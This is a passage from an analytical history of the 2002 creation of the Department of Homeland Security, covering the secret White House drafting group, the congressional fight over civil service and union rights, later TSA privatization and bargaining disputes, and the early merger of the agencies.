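Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) objected that the budget proposal would force nearly 250 of some 440 airports to give up their federal screeners, and saw it as a step toward privatizing the whole agency. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents about 47,000 TSA officers, argued that Gold+ would threaten their jobs and weaken security. *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past* (Wimbish, 2026) compared the administration's plans to the system before September 2001. The comparison is only partly fair, because contractors under both plans would answer to the TSA and not to the airlines. The objection about jobs is stronger, because federal screeners would lose their posts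 wherever a contractor took over.

Gold+ lasted about three months. In July, *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport* (Skores and Luhby, 2026) reported that Tampa had opted in. *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* (CBS News, 2026) listed two more airports, although Des Moines described itself as only "exploring participation" (Vasile, 2026, *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'*). On 24 August Tampa announced that it had studied the terms and would keep its federal screeners. Hours later, before any airport had switched, the TSA dropped Gold+ and promised an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program instead. When Vasile wrote three days later, the agency had not explained what that would involve.

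The budget proposal could produce better evidence than the pilot did, depending on how the TSA carried it out. Requiring airports to switch to private screeners would avoid the bias that arises when airports volunteer, but switching all the small ones at once would leave few similar airports with federal screeners for comparison. The TSA could instead switch them in randomly chosen groups and have the inspector general run identical covert tests before and after each change, both at airports that had switched and at those that had not.

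## Deciding to merge agencies into one department

On 6 June 2002, President Bush proposed moving the TSA from the Transportation Department into a new Department of Homeland Security, along with 21 other agencies and programs. The TSA was less than seven months old and had barely begun hiring screeners. Until that spring, Bush's administration had argued that the country did not need a homeland security department and that creating one would distract from the war on terrorism.

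Officials had three main options. A White House coordinator could try to make the agencies work together while they stayed in their existing departments. A new department could take over about eight agencies, most of them concerned with the borders. Or a much larger department could also absorb airport screening, the Secret Service and research on biological weapons. Congress would have to pass a law to create either department.

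### Proposals from before the attacks

The idea of a merger came from a federal commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, which reviewed national security between July 1998 and February 2001. The commission thought an attack on American soil could come within 25 years, and it recommended a National Homeland Security Agency made up of the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief. In March 2001 Representative Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create the agency, but the House had not voted on it by September.

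In September 2001 Congress had a design for a small merger, but the White House had no plan of its own and was only starting to think about the subject. In an interview for *Legislating Civil Service Reform* (Brook, King and colleagues, 2006), the White House aide Joel Kaplan recalled that Vice President Dick Cheney had taken on a review in May 2001 of how the government was organized to deal with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The admiral Cheney had hired to run it was due to start work within days of the attacks.

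### A coordinator without command

According to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, Cheney had decided by 14 September 2001 to recommend a White House coordinator, at least as a first step, and to put off the harder job of combining agencies. Bush announced the post on 20 September and gave it to Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania. An executive order on 8 October, 27 days after the attacks, created the Office of Homeland Security, run by Ridge, and a Homeland Security Council of senior officials, chaired by the president. The order did not disrupt any existing agency.

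The order directed Ridge to "coordinate" the executive branch's efforts, work with departments and identify priorities. The Congressional Research Service compared these powers with those of the Office of War Mobilization, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1943 to settle disputes between agencies over supplies and manpower. Under Roosevelt's order, that office could issue directives that agencies had to carry out. Ridge could not, so if an agency refused to cooperate, he had to take the matter to Bush. He didn't control the agencies' budgets either. His own office started out on emergency money that the president could spend at his discretion, and Congress was reluctant to give much more to an office whose duties Bush could change by signing another order.

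Ridge's attempt to reorganize the border agencies showed how little he could do. Bruce Lawlor, a National Guard general on his staff, described crossings on the Mexican border where the Customs Service ran one lane of traffic and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) ran the next, each with its own rules. Richard Falkenrath, Ridge's policy adviser, proposed merging these two agencies with the Coast Guard. Ridge's staff showed drafts to the departments that would lose agencies and sought their agreement, but every department objected that the loss would be devastating. When the plan came before Bush, Lawlor said, the cabinet secretaries "almost went into revolt," and the idea died. In *The Homeland Security Hash*, Light quotes Ridge as saying later that he had been the only person who thought it was a good idea.

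Bush was in the room and could have overruled his cabinet, so Ridge's weak legal powers do not by themselves explain this defeat. The wartime office study that the Congressional Research Service drew on concluded that a coordinator's office "is empty of power without presidential backing." A stronger executive order would have helped Ridge with routine disputes, but moving the Customs Service out of the Treasury Department against the Treasury secretary's wishes would have required Bush to insist, and probably Congress to act as well.

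Ridge also quarreled with Congress over whether he should testify. Committees wanted one official who could explain the whole domestic security effort, but Ridge declined to appear. He was an assistant to the president, a post that does not require Senate confirmation, and presidents of both parties have held that such aides give confidential advice and should not have to answer to Congress. These aides had traditionally testified only about serious allegations of personal misconduct, while cabinet secretaries testify regularly.

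Congress had faced a similar problem in 1944, when it worried about the wartime coordinator's accountability. It gave the coordinator's office a statutory charter and made the director subject to Senate confirmation. A similar law in 2002 could have brought Ridge before congressional committees without moving any agencies. But in April, the budget director, Mitch Daniels, reportedly suggested that Bush might be interested in creating a department to settle the dispute.

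### The Lieberman and Thornberry bills

Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, which held its first hearing on reorganization the day after the attacks. On 11 October 2001, three days after Bush's order, he and Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill for a Department of National Homeland Security. Its secretary would sit in the cabinet and on the National Security Council and, unlike Ridge, would run programs directly.

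Lieberman and Specter introduced a larger version on 2 May 2002 with Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat, and Thornberry introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bills would have created a department and, within the Executive Office of the President, a National Office for Combating Terrorism. The sponsors evidently thought a coordinator would still be needed after a merger, since most of the agencies that dealt with terrorism would remain outside the department.

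### The secret drafting group

After the cabinet rejected the border plan, Bush told his chief of staff, Andrew Card, to develop proposals for a department. Card set up a group of five, which began work on 23 April 2002. Its members were Falkenrath, Lawlor, Kaplan, budget official Mark Everson and White House lawyer Brad Berenson. They called themselves the G-5 and met in the emergency bunker under the White House. Card, Daniels and Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, oversaw them. Some accounts add Ridge to the overseers, but the list Kaplan gave Brook and colleagues instead adds Josh Bolten, Card's deputy, and Nick Calio, who handled relations with Congress.

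The group consulted neither cabinet secretaries nor congressional leaders. Kaplan said that secrecy gave its members freedom to deliberate, and that the reorganization had to happen all at once or opponents would whittle it away. Lawlor expected the agencies to put their turf before the mission. They had reason to worry, because Ridge's staff had just consulted everyone about a much smaller merger and made no progress. The secret group finished its plan in just over six weeks. Bush then told his cabinet what he was going to do and asked if there were any questions.

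Because the five worked in secret, nobody who ran the agencies could point out mistakes. The group had firm instructions to think big. They started with the agencies in the Senate bill, then considered the FBI, the National Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FAA, among others. To decide which of the Energy Department's laboratories to include, Falkenrath called a friend, who suggested Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Cheney asked for more on bioterrorism, so the group added a fourth division to the three it had planned.

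When Falkenrath later briefed congressional staff, each of them seemed to raise something the group had missed. Light notes that the organization chart lacked a high-level office for policy planning, which most cabinet departments have, and a chief intelligence officer. The department got both in 2005. Government Executive's *Failure Foretold* (2005) reprints Anne Laurent's judgment, made four days after the announcement, that the "hastily and secretly composed" plan was almost certain to fail. Her forecast does not prove that secrecy caused the department's later troubles, many of which could have followed from any merger of this size.

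The White House planned the announcement more carefully than the bill. Aides had scheduled three days of briefings and television appearances to the half hour, ending with a speech by Bush at 8 p.m. on 6 June. They had fact sheets and booklets but had not written the bill, and they expected to have about four weeks to do so. House Speaker Dennis Hastert wanted it much sooner. The group borrowed a drafting expert from the Justice Department and sent Congress a 38-page bill on 18 June.

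### Eight agencies or twenty-two

*The Department of Homeland Security* (Bush, 2002), the White House booklet proposing the department, listed 22 components, compared with about eight in the Senate plan.

| Part of the proposed department | Main components | Staff | 2003 budget request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border and transportation security | Coast Guard, TSA, INS, Customs Service, animal and plant inspectors, guards for federal buildings | 156,169 | $23.8 billion |
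| Emergency preparedness and response | FEMA, medical and nuclear response teams | 5,300 | $8.4 billion |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear countermeasures | Biodefense research, Livermore laboratory, Plum Island Animal Disease Center | 598 | $3.6 billion |
| Information analysis and infrastructure protection | Five small offices, mostly concerned with computer and telephone networks | 976 | $0.4 billion |
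| Secret Service | | 6,111 | $1.2 billion |
| Total | 22 components | 169,154 | $37.5 billion |

The plans differed less in staff than in number of components. The Coast Guard, the TSA, the INS and the Customs Service accounted for 86 percent of the larger department's proposed staff. The Senate plan was built around elements of the Coast Guard, Customs, the INS and FEMA, which together had about 110,000 employees, or 65 percent of the larger department's total. The TSA, with 41,300 employees, accounted for most of the difference.

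The small components still made the merger harder, because they helped spread it across eight of the 14 cabinet departments, each with its own congressional committees, and because their work had little in common. The booklet acknowledged that the new department would also rescue boaters, process applications for citizenship and help communities prepare for natural disasters.

The White House's best example supports the smaller plan. When a foreign ship approached an American port, the Coast Guard had authority over the vessel at sea, the INS over the people aboard and Customs over the goods, while the Agriculture Department dealt with certain cargoes. The agencies did not always share information quickly, so a terrorist or a dangerous cargo might get through. The Coast Guard could already act on behalf of the others, but the White House said this did not work well enough. Putting these inspectors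 under one secretary was a plausible remedy, and the new department could do that without including the Secret Service or a nuclear laboratory.

Another example gave more support to a wider merger. After a radiation leak, people need to take potassium iodide within hours to protect the thyroid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled distribution within ten miles of a power plant and FEMA farther out, while the Department of Health and Human Services controlled the national drug stockpile. One agency might order distribution while another decided against it. But a written agreement on who decides could also have solved this, and the booklet did not explain why a new department was needed.

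### Why the FBI and CIA stayed out

The booklet said that more than 100 government organizations had some responsibility for homeland security, so merging 22 of them would leave most outside the new department. The most important of those left out were the FBI, which would still lead the effort to prevent attacks inside the country, and the CIA, which would still gather intelligence abroad. The new department would have a unit to combine and analyze information from both and from other agencies. It would take only two offices from the FBI, one with 795 staff that protected computer networks and other infrastructure, and a preparedness office with 15.

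The White House explained leaving out the FBI and CIA by pointing out that both were already reforming themselves, and said the results would help the new department. The drafters had considered including the FBI, so the omission was deliberate. Both agencies had large duties unrelated to domestic security, but such duties had not kept the Coast Guard out of the department. Politics probably mattered more. The cabinet had nearly revolted over Customs and the INS, and a fight over the FBI and CIA would have been harder to win.

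The most serious objection to the design came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. It argued in testimony to Congress that the main failure before the attacks seemed to be poor coordination within and between the intelligence agencies. Bush was reorganizing other agencies before the congressional inquiry into that failure had finished. The watchlist gap described earlier fits this criticism, because the TSA would move to the new department while the State Department kept its longer list and the CIA and FBI still decided what information to pass on. A press report quoted by OODA Loop later said the department had to defend the country without the powers of the FBI, CIA or Pentagon.

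The merger would not fix the intelligence failure, but including the CIA and FBI might not have fixed it either. Both agencies had trouble sharing information internally, and a common secretary would not have changed the classification rules that kept names from the airlines.

### Why Bush changed his mind

The official explanation for the merger, that coordination had reached its limits, is incomplete. According to the booklet, Bush was persuaded by the experience of the previous months and by a study of the government's structure that he had ordered Ridge to conduct. Ridge's failure over the border agencies and his dispute with Congress support that account. But Bush never tried giving a coordinator the power to issue binding orders, and he planned to keep the Office of Homeland Security after the merger because coordination would still be necessary. Trouble at the borders could justify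 a border department, but it does not explain why Bush proposed a department with 22 components.

Fear of losing to Senate Democrats explains the timing better. Lieberman's first bill was six months old when Daniels hinted at a change of mind, and pressure for a department was growing in Congress. If a bill passed over Bush's opposition, the Democrats would get credit for the government's main response to the attacks just before the November elections. Light argues that the White House felt it could not let them lead on the issue. The drafters started from the Senate bill, which is good evidence that they had it in mind. Kaplan conceded that many people saw the administration as "brought along kicking and screaming," but insisted that the merger was far from inevitable and very hard to achieve.

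The announcement also overshadowed damaging news. On the same day, FBI agent Coleen Rowley told a Senate committee that, weeks before the attacks, her superiors had blocked her office's attempt to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student with links to al Qaeda. Her testimony may have influenced the date of the announcement, but it cannot have been the reason for the six weeks of drafting that came before it.

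The electoral explanation is also incomplete, because Bush could have claimed the issue by endorsing Lieberman's bill with a few changes. According to Light, the White House wanted to take the issue back and believed only the biggest merger in modern history would do it. This is plausible and fits the instructions to think big. It also fits the way the group picked Livermore, which looks more like a search for things to add than a plan to weaken or strengthen anything in particular.

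### The argument that the merger had another purpose

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, accept that Bush did not want to lose a major legislative battle, but they think he had a more important motive for supporting such a large department, which was to advance domestic policies unrelated to terrorism. Many of the agencies enforced environmental, safety or labor rules that his administration had little enthusiasm for. A merger could weaken enforcement of those rules without the public fight that asking Congress to repeal them would have provoked.

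The mechanism depends on whether new duties come with new money. In the two years before the attacks, the Coast Guard spent an average of 62 percent of its operating hours on work other than security, such as rescuing people and policing pollution and overfishing. Suppose it takes on security duties that need another 20 of every 100 hours, gets no extra budget, and takes all of that time from its other work. The hours for that work fall from 62 to 42, a cut of about a third, although the law still requires the Coast Guard to do all of it. A secretary whose career depends on preventing the next attack has little reason to reverse the cut.

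Bush's proposal met the main condition. The booklet said the department would cost no more than he had already requested for its parts, and that eliminating duplication would later save money. GAO warned that the merger would need substantially more money to have a chance of success. Cohen and colleagues argue that the White House's insistence on no new money and its drafters' willingness to consider including the NRC and the FAA make little sense unless it wanted to affect the agencies' older duties. They add that some of Bush's aides had warned of the risks to security, and that legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the merger threatened the agencies' other work.

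*Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) supports the case with evidence from the Coast Guard. The White House split some agencies, leaving much of Customs' authority over revenue at the Treasury, but it moved the whole Coast Guard, including its environmental regulators. A House committee had voted to leave the Coast Guard out, and Ridge had at first advised against including it. His advice is puzzling, because Brook and colleagues say that his adviser's border plan included the Coast Guard. The department created special offices to look after drug enforcement and privacy, but none for safety or the environment.

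According to figures Cuéllar cites, Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting fish and other marine life from April 2002 to March 2003 than in the comparison period, which reflected levels before the attacks. Hours spent on marine safety fell by 43 percent and on environmental protection by 64 percent. Annual spending on environmental protection dropped from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

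But the timing counts against the merger as the cause. The department opened in March 2003, so almost all of the fall in hours happened while the Coast Guard still belonged to the Transportation Department. It had started guarding ports and escorting ships within days of the attacks, and would have needed the hours for this under any secretary. The number of safety and environmental rules it issued also fell mostly before the move, from an average of 3.8 a year in the late Clinton administration to 2.6 in Bush's first two years. After the transfer it fell to about 2, so two-thirds of the decline came earlier. Cuéllar acknowledges that the cuts began before the merger and argues that the merger made them last, which is a more defensible claim.

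Cuéllar reports, from the department's own data, that the share of its total resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006. Light, writing in 2007, put homeland security at 65 percent of the department's budget, leaving 35 percent for other work. The large gap between these figures suggests that they depend heavily on how officials classify programs, and that part of the reported fall may be relabeling.

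Congress also tried to protect the Coast Guard's older duties through provisions in the Homeland Security Act. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, notes that the service joined the department without giving up any assets or responsibilities. Its 11 missions are now written into law, and six of them, including marine safety and environmental protection, count as non-security work. The Coast Guard later reported slight increases in hours for some of this work, such as enforcing fishing rules. But Cuéllar points out that the secretary could still shift the service's priorities despite these protections. The protections also came from legislators, so they reveal little about what the White House had wanted. The sociologist Charles Perrow says in *The Disaster after 9/11* that the merger displaced the missions of the agencies involved.

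Cohen and colleagues' argument is weakest on Bush's motive. His promise of no new spending has a simpler explanation, since Cheney had dismissed the idea of a department as a "big government" approach and Republicans would find it easier to support a merger that added no spending. The drafters considered the NRC and the FAA because they considered almost everything, and they left both out. Both would have been obvious targets if the drafters had wanted to weaken regulation. Cohen and colleagues leave it to historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers consciously intended to weaken it.

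There is better evidence that the White House used the merger for a different domestic purpose, to give managers more freedom in hiring, firing and paying federal employees. Bush had wanted this before the attacks, but Congress had shown little interest. Daniels told the drafting group to include some of these ideas, and Lawlor recalled that the group saw the department as an opportunity to change the civil service. Its members spent little time debating the decision to include them, which later held up the bill in the Senate for months.

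## Getting the Homeland Security Act through Congress

Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, 172 days after he proposed the department. ATSA, by comparison, had become law 69 days after the attacks. The House passed its bill within 50 days of the proposal, and Congress and the White House settled the final bill in the 20 days after the November election. The 102 days in between included a summer recess and an election campaign, but the main obstacle was a Senate dispute about the new department's power over its employees.

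### Seven weeks in the House

Dick Armey of Texas, the House majority leader, introduced Bush's bill, H.R. 5005, on 24 June. The merger affected the work of 12 House committees, any of which could have delayed the bill. Republican leaders sent it to all 12 at once, and the committees held hearings and drafted recommendations by 12 July. A temporary select committee of nine members, led by Armey, combined the recommendations into a single bill by 24 July. The House passed it two days later by 295 to 132 (Gressle, 2003, *Homeland Security Act of 2002*). Falkenrath, who had helped draft Bush's plan, called the process a "forced march."

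The House bill let the secretary and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service, write new rules on pay, job classification, appraisals, discipline, appeals and dealings with unions. It also preserved the president's power to end collective bargaining for groups of federal employees on national security grounds, and gave the secretary the same power. Connie Morella, a Maryland Republican, tried to limit this power but failed.

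### The case for flexibility and the case against

Bush's draft dealt with personnel in a few lines, which allowed a new system "notwithstanding" Title 5, the part of federal law that governs the civil service. Falkenrath later admitted to Brook and colleagues that the drafters did not know everything this would override. Title 5 also protects whistleblowers, and within two days the unions were accusing Bush of wanting to abolish those protections. Falkenrath said the drafters had never intended that.

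The administration's best argument was the merger itself, since the 22 agencies brought 17 unions, 77 collective bargaining agreements and eight payroll systems. Mason Alinger, a House committee aide, thought the department was doomed unless its managers could start again with a single system. Supporters also said it took too long to hire, move or dismiss people. When asked for examples, the administration cited slow relocations, a hypothetical drunken border guard and union rules about wearing radiation detectors, all of which proved open to dispute. Presidents had held the power to end collective bargaining since the 1970s, and Republicans saw no reason to weaken it in a department devoted to security.

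The unions feared that Bush would use the power widely. Earlier that year he had used it in US attorneys' offices, where more than 500 people had been trying to unionize, according to Representative Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat. The National Treasury Employees Union wanted a guarantee that transferred employees whose duties stayed the same would keep their bargaining rights. Opponents also argued that managers already had enough freedom. A speech in the Congressional Record (2002) listed existing powers to reassign staff, dismiss those who refused to move and pay bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary. It added that looser rules at the FAA and the Internal Revenue Service had not produced the intended results.

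The department needed to combine 77 agreements, but it could have done so without giving the secretary final authority over what replaced them. Congress had given the head of the TSA even more power over screeners a year earlier, with much less opposition. This was probably because the screeners were new federal employees with no existing rights to lose, while the merger would include tens of thousands of people who already had union contracts.

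### Five failed votes in the Senate

Democrats controlled the Senate by one seat, and Lieberman's committee had written its own version of the bill, which limited the president's power over union rights. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, and Zell Miller, a Georgia Democrat, offered a rival version that Bush supported. Lieberman said the rival version's sponsors considered the two 95 percent the same.

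In the Senate, a minority can usually prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate. Ending debate requires a procedure called cloture, which needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators.

| Date in 2002 | Version on which senators tried to end debate | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Lieberman | 50 | 49 |
| 25 September | Lieberman | 49 | 49 |
| 26 September | Lieberman, second vote on the same motion | 50 | 49 |
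| 26 September | Gramm–Miller | 44 | 53 |
| 1 October | Gramm–Miller | 45 | 52 |

In the first vote, every Republican present voted against ending debate, including Lieberman's original co-sponsor, Arlen Specter. Miller was the only Democrat to join them.

By late September, Democrats Ben Nelson of Nebraska and John Breaux of Louisiana and Republican Lincoln Chafee of Rhode Island had also proposed a compromise. The department would try to negotiate new personnel rules with the unions, and if negotiations failed, a board appointed entirely by the president would decide. The president could still end collective bargaining for security reasons, but with some protection against arbitrary use of that power. Conrad Burns objected that this gave the president another hurdle to clear before he could manage the department.

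Lieberman believed that 51 senators supported the compromise, so Democrats tried to end debate on the Gramm–Miller version, expecting to amend it with the compromise. Republicans favored the Gramm–Miller version but blocked a vote on it. In the Congressional Record (2002), Lieberman complains that they wanted to vote on it "without anyone else having a right to amend it." Democrats contributed to the delay by refusing the straight vote on Bush's plan that Republicans wanted, but in the last week of September it was mostly Republicans who blocked a bill that probably had a majority.

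Each side later told Brook and colleagues that it had been willing to compromise. A lobbyist for the Treasury employees' union said the White House stopped wanting a compromise as the election approached, because it preferred to campaign on the issue. Berenson, who had coordinated the drafting of Bush's bill, blamed the Senate's Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, who he thought needed the unions' support in the election. Both accounts are plausible, since both parties had reason to think waiting would help them. Congress was also under less pressure to finish than it had been with ATSA, because the agencies were already operating in their old departments. In October the Senate turned to the resolution authorizing war with Iraq.

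### The election and the November bill

In more than three dozen public statements between August and the election on 5 November, Bush criticized the Senate or blamed "special interests" for the delay. Republicans used the issue against two Democratic senators, Jean Carnahan of Missouri and Max Cleland of Georgia, who had lost both legs and an arm in the Vietnam War. Both had voted to end debate on Lieberman's version, so they had supported creating a department, but not on Bush's terms. Both lost their seats, and Republicans won a Senate majority.

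The dispute over the bill was not the only issue in these races, so its effect on the results is uncertain, but its effect on Congress is clearer. The Associated Press' *Senate Approves Homeland Security Department* (2002) reports that many Democrats dropped their resistance after a defeat attributed partly to this fight. Minnesota Daily's *Key lawmakers endorse Bush’s homeland measure* reports that Nelson, Breaux and Chafee conceded that the election had strengthened their opponents' bargaining position.

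The three senators reached a deal with the White House on 12 November, and Armey introduced it as H.R. 5710 the same day. The department would have to consult the unions before changing personnel rules. If the two sides disagreed, federal mediators would have 30 days to help, according to EHS Today, and the secretary could then impose the changes after explaining them to Congress. PBS NewsHour's *House Passes Homeland Security Bill* (2002) reported that the president would have to notify Congress at least ten days before ending bargaining for any group, and that the exclusion could last up to four years.

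The new bill's personnel section was much closer to Bush's position than to the unions'. The Congressional Research Service (2002) found only three differences between it and the personnel section of the bill the House had passed in July. John Sweeney, head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said the new bill would strip workers of their rights. Kay Coles James, director of the Office of Personnel Management, answered in her *Statement by OPM Director Kay Coles James on Passage of Legislation* that it preserved basic civil service principles.

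The House passed H.R. 5710 on 13 November by 299 to 121, with no committee review. The Senate put nearly identical text into H.R. 5005 and passed it on 19 November by 90 to 9. The House accepted the Senate's small changes on 22 November, and Bush signed the act three days later.

### What else went into the act

Ted Stevens and Susan Collins, Republican senators from Alaska and Maine, obtained protection for the Coast Guard's older, non-security missions. Alaska has almost half of the American coastline and a fishing industry that depends on the Coast Guard for rescue and for keeping out foreign trawlers. Under the senators' language in the Gramm–Miller version, the Coast Guard would remain a distinct service whose commandant reported directly to the secretary. The secretary could not significantly change its non-security missions or divert its ships and aircraft to other parts of the department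 without a new law. In an emergency, the president could waive the limit on changing missions for up to 90 days. The inspector general would review the service's performance of all its missions every year. The final act kept most of these provisions.

Stevens also objected to a clause in Bush's draft that would have let the secretary merge or abolish almost any unit after giving Congress 90 days' notice. The Gramm–Miller version instead required both chambers to approve any reorganization plan.

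The most disputed additions appeared in November, shortly before the House vote. One protected vaccine makers from some lawsuits, and another gave similar protection to makers of airport security equipment. A third allowed companies that had moved abroad to avoid US taxes to keep winning government contracts. The bill also provided for a research center at Texas A&M University. Democrats called these provisions favors for Republican supporters. Gramm replied that companies supplying a war effort had long received legal protection.

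An amendment to remove the additions failed 52 to 47 after Bush personally lobbied senators. According to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Passes Homeland Security Bill* (2002), some moderate Republicans also disliked the additions and made their leader, Trent Lott, promise to reconsider them in January. Timing helped the provisions survive. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that most House members had already left Washington and that a spokesman for the Speaker had suggested the House might not act on a revised bill. Breaux doubted that the House would let the bill die, and it later approved the Senate's minor changes by voice vote. Congress repealed the vaccine provisions early in 2003.

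### The personnel system in court

DHS and the personnel office published their new rules in February 2005, more than two years after the act. The rules replaced the standard pay scale with one tied more closely to performance, restricted what unions could negotiate, and let the department override agreements it had already signed. The unions sued. In August 2005 Judge Rosemary Collyer blocked the rules on labor relations and employee appeals shortly before they were due to take effect.

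In June 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the district judge's ruling against the DHS labor rules. The act required any new system to ensure that employees could bargain collectively, and the court held that an agreement means little if one side can cancel it at will. The court overturned her ruling on the rules for employee appeals as premature, because DHS had not yet disciplined anyone under them. The requirement to protect bargaining came from Bush's own draft of the bill.

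DHS later used parts of the system, including new appraisals, for some employees. In 2008 Congress stopped funding it, and the department returned to the ordinary civil service rules.

Brook and colleagues, writing while the lawsuit was under way, suggested that the drafters' secrecy and vague wording had made the bill easier to pass but postponed the real argument. As they suggested, the argument came later, in the courts, because Congress never decided how far the secretary could restrict bargaining. The Defense Department obtained similar powers in 2003, also by appealing to national security (Brook and King 2011), and Congress repealed the resulting system in 2009.

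### Union rights for airport screeners

The TSA's screeners were outside this system, because ATSA let the head of the TSA set their working conditions. In January 2003 James Loy used that power to forbid collective bargaining, saying it was incompatible with fighting terrorism. Screeners could still join a union, but it could not negotiate a contract for them. In 2011 John Pistole allowed bargaining on a limited range of subjects, and screeners chose the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) to represent them. David Pekoske later widened the range, and the TSA signed a new contract with the union in 2024.

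Because these rights came from officials rather than a statute, later officials could try to withdraw them. On 7 March 2025 DHS ended the screeners' bargaining rights. It said this would remove "bureaucratic hurdles" and claimed that the government was paying hundreds of officers to work full-time on union business (News4JAX, 2025). AFGE called the claims fabricated and said the administration was punishing it for opposing other policies in court. Its president, Everett Kelley, told a House committee that the decision violated the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make decisions, and warned of harm to aviation security (Kelley, 2025).

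In June 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ordered DHS to restore the contract while the case continued. In December the TSA tried again to end it, relying on a separate decision that Noem had made in September. The new policy would have canceled the contract and all pending grievances from 11 January 2026, according to FEDagent's *Trump Administration Moves to End TSA Union Representation Despite Court Order*. Bloomberg Government's *TSA Tries to Sidestep Court Order by Canceling Union Again* reported that the union said it had never heard of the September decision. The judge also blocked this attempt.

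In July 2026 the judge refused to lift the original order, finding that the government had failed to rebut two independent grounds for it, according to Law360's *DHS Can't Undo Order Halting TSA Union Deal Cancellation*. In October, *TSA took away its officers’ chairs. The union isn’t sitting quietly* (Newhouse, 2026) described several steps the administration had taken to weaken screeners' bargaining rights. In November, AFGE's *TSA’s 25th Anniversary is Time to Renew Commitment to Federal Workers* (2026) was still making the case for the federal workforce.

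President Trump used the broader presidential power that senators argued over in 2002 to end collective bargaining at most federal agencies. In July 2026, unions at the Defense Department asked a judge to restore theirs (Wagner, 2026, *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*). The unions' fear that a president would use the power widely proved justified, though more than 20 years later and under a different president.

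### Whether the flexibility was worth the delay

The disputed powers were not worth months of delay. The labor rules never took effect, and DHS abandoned the rest of the personnel system within six years. The September compromise would have let a board of Bush's appointees settle disputes with the unions, so he could have had much of the control he wanted without waiting for the election. The House would still have had to agree, but its Republican leaders were unlikely to reject a bill that Bush supported.

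The courts left the new pay and appraisal rules alone. A defender of the system could therefore argue that it failed because DHS overreached in writing the rules, and that a more modest version might have survived. But the administration had the least need to restrict bargaining over pay and appraisals, and a compromise in September could have included those changes.

The delay's effect on security is harder to estimate, because the agencies kept working and starting the merger two months earlier would also have meant earlier disruption. The dispute may have helped Republicans win the Senate, which may be why the White House was willing to wait.

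## Merging 22 agencies and running the department

On 25 November 2002, the day he signed the Homeland Security Act, Bush sent Congress a plan for the merger. The plan took effect without a vote. It set dates for moving the agencies and listed the new department's offices, but left out how the department would budget, manage its personnel or connect its computers. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials were working on some of these separately and had included only what the act required. The plan also referred to financial tables that the White House did not release with it, so outsiders could not see how much money would move with each agency.

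### Opening the department

The act took effect after 60 days. The Senate confirmed Tom Ridge as secretary by 94 to 0 on 22 January 2003, and DHS opened when he took office two days later. At first it consisted mainly of Ridge's office and a few new units. On 1 March about three dozen agencies and programs joined it, including the TSA, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and FEMA. The usual count of 22 presumably combines some of the smaller programs. The last transfers were complete by 30 September.

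Most of the large agencies moved intact, but the department broke up the INS. Its inspectors and the Border Patrol joined the customs inspectors in a border bureau of about 30,000 people, now called Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Investigators from the INS and the Customs Service formed Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had about 14,000 people. A third agency took over applications for citizenship and other immigration benefits.

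Officials expected the department to have about 170,000 employees, including about 18,000 in the Washington area. By 2005, the figure usually cited was 180,000.

### Money, offices and computers

The $35.5 billion that the agencies reportedly brought with them was Bush's request for fiscal year 2003, which Congress had not yet approved. Meanwhile, most departments were running on temporary laws that held spending near the previous year's level. Congress let Ridge move about $500 million between accounts, provided he spent it on its original purposes. For fiscal year 2004 Bush requested $29.4 billion, half of it for border and transportation security. The division that was supposed to combine intelligence and protect infrastructure would get $829 million, less than 3 percent of the total.

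The administration first planned to lease a headquarters in northern Virginia, then chose a building on a Navy site in northwest Washington. Light notes that this put Ridge miles from the White House, the Capitol and the agencies he was supposed to run. In May 2003 Ridge's chief information officer told Congress that the department was about 70 percent done mapping its existing computer systems, which ran more than 2,000 applications.

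Ridge also had to build a headquarters from almost nothing. A Washington Post assessment from September 2003, cited by the Congressional Research Service, described a very small staff around him and a chief of staff, Bruce Lawlor, who left the deputy secretary out of some important decisions. Repeated budget crises led officials to make emergency cuts to port security and air marshals, which Congress then reversed. The same assessment found that the agencies themselves were continuing their work. They had arrived with staff, managers and routines.

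Combining support services was one of the easier tasks. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Management Challenges Facing the Department of Homeland Security* (2005) records the following figures, which Christopher Cox, a California Republican, gave at a hearing that April.

| Support service | Inherited | By April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel offices | 22 | 7 |
| Payroll systems | 8 | 2 |
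| Providers of financial services | 19 | 8 |
| Property management systems | 22 | 3 |

These reductions did not give headquarters control over the work. Richard Skinner, the acting inspector general, told the same hearing that most support staff still answered to their own agencies. Seven purchasing offices outside the chief procurement officer's direct control handled about 80 percent of the $11 billion the department planned to commit that year. The department had chiefs for finance, purchasing and computers, but Skinner doubted they had enough staff or authority to enforce common goals.

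### What auditors found

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal programs that are especially vulnerable to waste or in need of major change. GAO added DHS in 2003, when the department had hardly begun work, because several of the 22 agencies already had serious management problems and combining them would be difficult.

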